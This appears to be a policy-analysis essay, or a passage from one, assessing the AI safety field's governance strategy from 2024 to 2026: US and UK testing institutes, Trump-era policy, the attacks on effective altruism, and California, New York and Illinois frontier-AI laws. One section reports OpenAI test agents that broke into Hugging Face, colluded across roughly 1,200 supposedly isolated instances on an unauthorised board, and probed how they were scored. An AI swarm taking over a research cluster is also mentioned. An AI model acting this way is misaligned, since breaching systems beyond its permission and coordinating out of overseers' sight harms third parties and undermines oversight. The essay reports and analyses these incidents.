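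The technology industry's move to the right is another candidate. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the largest venture capital firms, gave Biden's AI policy as a reason for endorsing Trump in July 2024. They also complained about Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised gains, so they might well have switched without the AI order. Elon Musk, Trump's biggest donor, supported SB 1047, the bill that most divided the industry. By December the political scientist Jon Askonas, who knew the Washington right well, was predicting in an interview with Lee (*Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*) that existential risk would not be a priority for the new government.

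Once Trump was in office, companies and rivalry with China were the most visible influences on AI policy. Google complained in its March 2025 submission to the White House that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, as quoted in Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Even so, it wanted the government to develop voluntary tests for major risks. In May 2026, after Mythos, Trump postponed his own order on AI and cybersecurity shortly after speaking with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. He told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". The remark hints that a proposal can suffer because the AI safety field is known to like it, though this effect is hard to measure. Trump signed the order on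 2 June anyway.

The evidence suggests that advocacy made the reversal somewhat sharper and gave its supporters a vocabulary, but that the reversal would have happened anyway. Advocacy's part in it matters less to the bet than one might expect. Under the invented figures used earlier, governance work is worth twice as much as technical research, and 30 per cent of that value survives a hostile turn. If the field's advocacy raised the chance of a hostile turn from 40 to 50 per cent, the expected value of governance work would fall from 1.44 to 1.3 times that of technical research, a loss of about a tenth. At even odds of a hostile turn, governance work would be the worse choice only if its value after the turn were negative, meaning that the field ended up worse off than if it had never tried.

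### Persuading governments to race

Ben Landau-Taylor thinks the net effect of advocacy could well be negative. His essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), appeared eleven days after the revocation, and the danger he describes comes from advocates succeeding. To get officials to regulate AI, advocates have to convince them that it will be enormously powerful. But he says the American government has responded to every powerful new technology of the past century by developing it for military purposes. He therefore expects that a government that believed the warnings would take over the research, probably with the same researchers, and go faster.

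His evidence is what happened when the field made the same argument to technology investors. Peter Thiel met DeepMind's founder at an event held by the organisation that became MIRI, and became DeepMind's first investor. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and within months helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked leading figures, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that they agreed this was plausible and gave him no reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk.

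*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times, takes the same view of the labs, though it is otherwise fairly kind to the movement. It says effective altruists "have probably accelerated AI's progress" by helping to start competing companies. But this history is much better evidence about founding and funding AI companies than about talking to officials. Most of it happened before the governance bet, and the founders often justified their companies as places to do safety research. Anyone persuaded by this history has at least as much reason to distrust technical work inside the labs, where many critics of the bet would have sent people instead.

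The government's behaviour since then fits his prediction only in part. Trump has launched the Genesis Mission, which will use federal scientific data to train AI models, and his energy secretary has compared it to the Manhattan Project. Nesbit's *The Great AI Sellout*, a hostile account, describes the mission as a handover of public data to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other private firms. So Washington did decide to race, but it left the companies in charge. Trump's reported reasons were money and China, and warnings that AI might kill everyone do not seem to have persuaded him to race.

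Mythos provided a better test, because officials then became convinced that a particular model was dangerous. The White House began preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) finds more caution in two June 2026 directives, although both also claim to speed up the adoption of advanced AI. Alarm led to some restraint and some racing, a less bleak result than Landau-Taylor expected but not as good as advocates had hoped.

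He also argues against trying to buy time, because American institutions are getting less competent and an AI that arrives in 2032 may arrive under a worse government than one that arrives in 2027. This would be a strong objection if advocates wanted the time for governments to improve, but most want it for technical research, whose results accumulate even while institutions decay. A reader discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a dangerous technology would probably do a good deal of smaller damage first, and that slower development would leave time to learn from it. The same reader agreed that the field's leaders had made bad mistakes, citing the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023.

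### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies get rules written for their own benefit, typically because only large firms can afford to comply. Sacks accused what he called the "doomer industrial complex" of seeking regulatory capture through fearmongering. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that in November 2025 Sacks blamed this network, which he linked to effective altruism, for the public's distrust of AI and put the cost of the plot at $1 billion.

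The accusation has some basis. Chan himself says that the plan was to invest heavily in Anthropic, partly for a "seat at the table". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The field's main funder expected to give away over $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, although it says the money is for technical work, security and training rather than lobbying. A person with no view on AI risk could reasonably wonder whether the company, the funder and the evaluators were independent of one another.

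The charge explains policy poorly, though. If AI companies stood to gain from safety rules, we would expect more of them to ask for such rules. In March 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to require tests when there was evidence of serious national security risks, while Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also refused to let the military use its models for some purposes, and the administration responded by designating it a supply chain risk. A company trying to capture its regulator would have had good reason to avoid that quarrel. A rule that suits Anthropic may also still be a good rule, since Sacks's argument about who benefits leaves open whether the models are dangerous.

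In September 2026 Sacks wrote that the testing non-profit METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside assessment team with the consulting firm Accenture, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report. The timing does not prove that the criticism led to the announcement. But the 2024 plan needed evaluators whom governments would trust, and the field's closeness to one company gave its opponents an easy way to question the evaluators' independence.

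### The campaign against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement, founded by academics at Oxford, whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of AI safety's funders and staff come from it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican, who was hostile to effective altruism and joined the campaign against it, put the post's views at 170 million in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Within days of the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and Altman and Musk supported him.

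The administration responded by attacking the movement. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruists of trying to strong-arm the military. Trump called the warnings a hoax by the same people who had invented climate change, in posts collected in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). According to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), a White House memo described the movement as globalist and sect-like and accused it of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for farmed animals.

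This is the clearest case of warnings about AI provoking hostility, but it is weak evidence about the governance bet. The episode came twenty months after the revocation, so it cannot have caused the revocation. A researcher and several chief executives at AI companies set it off, and they would have spoken out even if every policy analyst in the field had moved into a laboratory. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way of discrediting public anxiety before it led to legislation. She adds that officials feared losing ground to China and unsettling a stock market that AI companies had pushed up.

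Members of the movement replied that their critics had the wrong target. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health and development had for years received much more of its money. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire the movement, wondered how a government that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

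Neither reply deals with the political problem. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, most were white, male and highly educated, and their average age was 32. A field that draws its staff and money from such a group is easy for a Republican administration to caricature. That weakness predated the governance bet, but it mattered more once the field needed officials of both parties to trust it.

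According to World Journal, the administration and its allies adopted some of the field's recommendations despite the attacks, while pushing the advocates aside. In October Trump appointed Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had compared warnings of extinction to a death cult, to a new Super Intelligence Force. Sacks wants professional auditors to do the checking, rather than the non-profits that have worked with the AI companies for years. Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, and that his side had already won over the public.

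## Government AI institutes and the experts placed in public service

The best evidence that part of the governance bet survived is that governments still test AI models. Lawrence Chan's April 2026 list of reasons for optimism included the government AI institutes, most of which still existed and many of which had grown. The American institute has since lost a second director, changed its name again and stopped publishing its research. Whether it counts as having survived depends on what one thinks its purpose was.

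### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes mostly voluntary technical standards. Its job was to work out how to test powerful models and to advise developers on making them safer. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not cover every leading company.

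NIST would have worked on AI even without the AI safety field. It had already published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Just after the 2024 election, the policy researcher Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that the framework dwelt on many kinds of bias and advised companies to consult environmental groups, among others, about the use of AI. The field probably had more influence on which dangers the new institute studied than on whether the government employed AI testers at all.

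Ball argued in the same essay that Republicans might be willing to hire good technical people to study major AI risks, though he knew that some wanted to disband the institute. He was careful not to call this a prediction, but something close to it happened. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

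People disagreed about what the new name meant. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the core mission was the same. Paulo Carvao (2025) thought the change marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

MacKenzie was closer to the truth for the first year. FedScoop reports that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, so its budget did not fall after the change of president. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI reported the same month that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in a product that could operate a computer for its user. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations,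 including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Carvao was right, however, that priorities had changed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick's examples of the "demonstrable risks" CAISI would study were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He added foreign influence through adversaries' AI, but left out models that escape human control, which Biden's order had named. In late 2024 the institute published its pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, whereas its best-known reports since the renaming concern Chinese models. Such reports are useful to an administration that sees AI as a race with China, even if it has no interest in catastrophic risk.

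It is harder to say who saved the institute. MacKenzie credited lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, told the administration that the ability to evaluate advanced AI would become "more critical". Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, and OpenAI later asked policymakers to give it more money. Companies have good reason to like a tester that cannot stop a release and need not publish its findings. The AI safety field helped create the institute, but industry support probably did at least as much as the field did to keep it open.

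### The British institute

Britain's institute has had more money and has kept more of its original purpose. It grew out of the taskforce the government funded in April 2023, and became a permanent body at the time of the Bletchley summit. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People worried about catastrophe lost little from this change. The institute still tests leading models and also funds alignment research outside government.

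| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| First name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name in November 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | AI Security Institute |
| Yearly budget | $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | about $80 million |
| Staff working on AI safety in 2025, by McAleese's estimate | 10 | 75 |

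AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of the British one, and the British figure is inferred from that ratio. On these rough figures, both governments spend about $1 million a year for each person McAleese counted, so the institutes differ mostly in scale. The American institute had to cover far more companies with its much smaller staff.

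The field supplied some of the people who shaped the British institute. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had helped run the research institute GovAI, and in 2025 she became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Taxpayers funded the institute, though, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, so he would probably have founded a similar body anyway. Without the field's recruits, it might well have hired ordinary civil servants and consultants, who would have needed months or years before they could test a frontier model.

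Hiring these recruits also took little away from technical research, because building tests in government is still technical research. Irving's later move to Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, suggests that a few years in government need not end a researcher's technical career.

### Experts on loan

Many technically trained people reach government through temporary posts. Agencies cannot match the salaries of AI companies and often hire slowly. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, which may continue to pay them. Private fellowships work similarly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, runs the best-known fellowship in AI policy. It trains its fellows and helps them find a place for up to two years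 in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank.

In October 2023 *Politico*'s Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts. Critics saw the fellows as an influence network for Open Philanthropy, which had links to OpenAI and Anthropic, working in the offices that might write rules for both companies. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards speculative disasters.

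The concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, and it would have applied equally to fellows paid by an oil company. It is less convincing as an account of how much power the fellows had, because a congressional fellow drafts what a member of Congress wants drafted. If the network had controlled Washington's AI policy, it probably would have gotten the institute written into law. The 2024 bills that would have done this never became law, so Lutnick could rename the institute and change its priorities by announcement.

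The fellowships are the part of this bet most clearly attributable to the field, since they would not have existed in this form without its money. But it is almost impossible to tell what the fellows changed. The number of fellows placed is a poor guide. The number who still held public posts after January 2025 would be better, but it would need adjusting, because some would have entered public service without a fellowship. A staffer in Congress was less exposed to Trump's return than an expert on loan to an agency, whose position depended on the new political appointees.

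Collin Burns's case shows both the demand for such people and the difficulty of keeping them. Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and was out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the *Washington Post*'s account that Burns was asked to resign once the White House realised where he had worked, while AP reports that he was fired. The Trump administration evidently wanted somebody with his skills, but Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. The 2024 plan had concentrated much of the field's talent at Anthropic, which made it harder for those people to serve a government quarrelling with the company.

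### The federal turn after Mythos

By spring 2026, Mythos had given the administration a practical reason to care about testing. Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government secrets, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

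The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made in May let CAISI test their models before release. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

Most of this predated the crisis. The department had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as continuing under updated terms. The taskforce was also created under Biden. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its original members as experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.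 According to a later note on the page, the taskforce kept growing under CAISI.

The existing institute may have saved the government as much as nine months. It opened in November 2023 and signed its first company agreements nine months later, in August 2024. At that pace, a government starting from nothing when Mythos appeared in April 2026 would have signed its first agreements in January 2027. That estimate is generous, because alarm would have sped things up and the NSA could have tested models' hacking skills without CAISI. Even three months would have been useful in a year when new models appeared every few weeks. That head start is probably the most concrete federal benefit for which the field can claim partial credit.

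The field can also claim a little indirect credit for the alarm. Anthropic, where it had placed so many people, chose to restrict Mythos instead of selling it to everyone. But that credit comes from putting safety-minded people inside a company, which the field could have done without ever hiring a lobbyist.

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the leading role to other agencies. An earlier draft, which he had been due to sign on 21 May, would have asked for up to 90 days of government access before a model reached other partners, while some industry officials wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, shows that the signed version allowed 30. It also shows that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, which would have given the department that housed the government's AI testers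 no formal part in pre-release testing.

The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the development of a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is among those consulted.
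2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers may volunteer to have a model assessed, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence or permission to release a model. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both the draft and the signed order ruled that out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define which models it covers or much of the testing process, relies on existing funding, and will not reach any important developer that declines to take part.

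The government was still willing to impose restrictions. In the same month, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, it blocked access to Mythos and another advanced Anthropic model, Fable 5, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, until Lutnick announced that the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Companies under the voluntary framework could therefore still face an abrupt ban, and the government had published no standard for what would trigger one.

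Publishing the framework might have helped, but when the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, which have the necessary clearances and take no money from the developers.

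A public test of hacking ability could serve as a guide for hackers, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. It is a weaker reason to hide who takes part, how the process works and what happens to a model that fails.

The new tests also cover less than the field wanted. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. A classified measure of hacking skill can show that a model could break into a computer, but not whether it would do so without being asked. A related memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June requires AI systems used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable", but it covers only the systems the government adopts and does not restrict what companies train or release.

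### Less publication and more White House control

CAISI's position worsened over the summer, though its budget did not change. Chris Fall, the former Energy Department official who replaced Burns, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government. CAISI was not among the programme's named participants, according to NDTV. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

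By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match Trump's new name for AI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two advisers to help manage the centre in April. Two former officials told AP of a looser arrangement, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

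The change could turn out to be useful. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary, and some people told AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Others feared that officials would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Because the reports are unpublished, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

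The centre's names have therefore been a poor guide to its work. Its testers carried on after the June 2025 renaming, which had looked like a defeat. By the autumn of 2026 its staff had lost much of their independence from the White House and the public could no longer read their results, even though the centre had the same budget, more company agreements and the president's explicit interest in testing.

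### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that was not meant to be part of it. Governments had founded AI institutes for just this sort of event. Much of the public account of what the agents did came from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. *Fortune* reported that both published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI.

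METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

That last finding matters most for safety, and a measure of hacking ability could not have produced it. If the agents had been cheating, better security around the answers might prevent a repeat. But if they broke into another company while trying to work out how they would be judged, any test that leaves its scoring unclear could produce similar behaviour. Developers would then have to look for it in what the agents write to themselves and to each other. Discovering this required people who had spent years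 studying how models behave under evaluation, and few of them worked outside the AI companies.

METR and Redwood would almost certainly not exist without the AI safety field, whose members founded them and supplied much of their staff and money. The field deserves far more credit for them than for either government institute. This is awkward for both sides of the argument about the bet. People who wanted more technical research can say that technical organisations mattered most in an emergency. Supporters of governance can reply that the 2024 plan steered people into evaluations so that outsiders could tell companies and governments what had gone wrong.

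Such investigators have limited independence because they must rely on records that the company lets them see, and AP notes that AI companies can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them. Rob Wiblin, in a post-election podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants the new Congress to question company staff under oath, partly because he thinks the public still lacks the full story of an AI swarm that took over an OpenAI research cluster. A government agency with legal powers could demand records that METR has to ask for, but no federal agency had both those powers and METR's expertise.

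### The White House accord

The accord that Trump presented on 29 September moved the United States further towards private checking. According to NDTV Profit, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their systems worked as the designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the arrangement.

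Independent auditing and limits on runaway agents are close to what the field had asked companies to accept. The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's disclosures of similar break-ins are a more obvious cause of the accord than anything advocates did that month. But the companies already had an idea of how outside checks should work, partly because METR and others had spent years developing it.

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology non-profit Upturn, asked AP what role government testing was supposed to play if companies set up their own evaluators or hired outside ones. One answer is that government testers could check those evaluators, since the companies choose and pay them. That would take a larger staff than CAISI has. A Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, puts the cost of an adequate centre at $67 million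 to $155 million a year, plus upfront spending on secure computing.

Wiblin calls CAISSI "the likely home of US AI regulation" and wants its funding attached to bills that Trump could not easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. The most advanced proposal is a more modest bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would make the centre permanent in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. The funding would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget, and Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

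## State and European AI laws that passed or survived

California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI between September 2025 and July 2026, when the federal government was mostly hostile to the idea. Defenders of the governance bet rely heavily on these laws because only a legislature or a court can remove them, whereas a commerce secretary can rename a testing institute by announcement. The European Union's rules for the most capable models also survived the reversal. The AI safety field helped bring about several of these laws, but it is much less clear that they have changed what AI companies do.

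### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The most demanding of the state bills is the one that failed. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and more than $100 million worth of computing, to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on developers at four points:

1. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check.
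2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not go ahead.
3. Every year an outside auditor had to check the developer's compliance, and a senior executive had to sign a statement about it.
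4. After a safety incident, the developer had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general.

The ban on unreasonably risky models mattered most. It applied to a company's own use of a model as well as to sales, so a developer probably couldn't have used a dangerous model internally to help build the next one.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet, so a company may promise very little, but the attorney general can sue if it breaks its promises.

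The table compares both bills with the laws that followed. The row for AB 1405, a 2026 California law that regulates auditors, describes the bill as it stood in mid-2025.

| Law | Who is covered | Publishing, testing and reporting | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of training compute | Publish a redacted safety protocol; test before use or release; report incidents in 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Audits and fines from January 2026 |
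| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report incidents in 15 days; send confidential summaries of risks from internal use | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York (final version 2026) | Same thresholds | Similar to California, but incidents in 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | None | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
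| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Same thresholds | Similar to California, but incidents in 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure filings January 2027, frameworks January 2028 |
| AB 1405, California (2026) | AI auditors | Enrol with the state and describe their methods before auditing | Regulates the auditors | No fines on developers | January 2027 |

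SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban, shutdown requirement and audits. It also left out a duty on data centre operators to find out which customers were training very large models, and a board to oversee the definition of a covered model.

Lawmakers scaled back SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they responded to opponents by removing audits that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach".

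SB 1047 capped its fines at 10 per cent of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For the cheapest model it covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the training cost, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company it classifies as large. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to publish a required document. SB 1047 allowed its training-cost fines only when a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

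The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how SB 53's narrower wording can leave an incident outside its reporting rules. Most of the incidents that the law requires developers to report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of those from the break-in. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' unauthorised message board might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that it didn't. OpenAI would have found it harder to avoid reporting under SB 1047, which covered any incident in which a model acted without being asked, or a developer's controls failed badly, and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

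SB 53 names models that evade their developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but Lutnick left such models off his list of dangers for the federal centre to study.

### Did the failed bill help?

SB 53 followed fairly directly from Newsom's veto of SB 1047. After the veto, he set up a working group of academics to advise him on the most powerful models. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, from the policy tracking firm MultiState, suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light".

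Without SB 1047 and its veto, Newsom would have had much less reason to commission the report. The veto also delayed regulation less than it might appear, since SB 1047's audits and fines would have started on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. The main loss was that SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047.

SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 pass in California. A bill like SB 53 might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had proposed it first, but legislators had little reason to accept a modest bill before they had seen an ambitious one, and industry opponents seem unlikely to have conceded the principle without a fight.

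In New York, the effect was more mixed. The legislature had passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the bill barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the amended text published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the original, dropping the ban on risky releases.

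SB 53 gave Hochul a substitute that another Democratic governor had already accepted. Without it she might have vetoed the bill or signed something stronger, and there's no good way to tell which.

New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, fees on large developers pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also write rules, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This office may be the most useful part of the law, because its own income and rulemaking power let it add detail without another vote by the legislature.

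### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

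Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company whose framework allowed it to release a very dangerous model. These audits are valuable because they make company promises more believable, but they don't require companies to make stricter ones.

California's AB 1405 has a similar limitation. Auditors must enrol with the state before carrying out any audit that a state statute requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). SB 53 requires no audits, so AB 1405 would not on its own lead to an audit of any frontier AI company.

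Rules about who may audit could also hurt the field. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) drew on conversations with people involved in drafting federal bills and warned that some versions would license only for-profit evaluators. Others would exclude evaluators that take money from funders linked to AI companies, which could rule out METR and Apollo Research. This account is second-hand, and the drafts are not public. If it is right, an auditing law could shut out the people who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and advocates would be badly mistaken to count it as a victory.

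### The fight over preemption

Preemption is a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The first serious attempt was the ten-year moratorium that the House put into Trump's tax bill in May 2025. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied it to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Child safety groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigned against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it in the *New York Times*.

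Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she backed out, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and would probably have won without the AI safety field, which was a small part of the coalition but benefited as much as anyone from the result.

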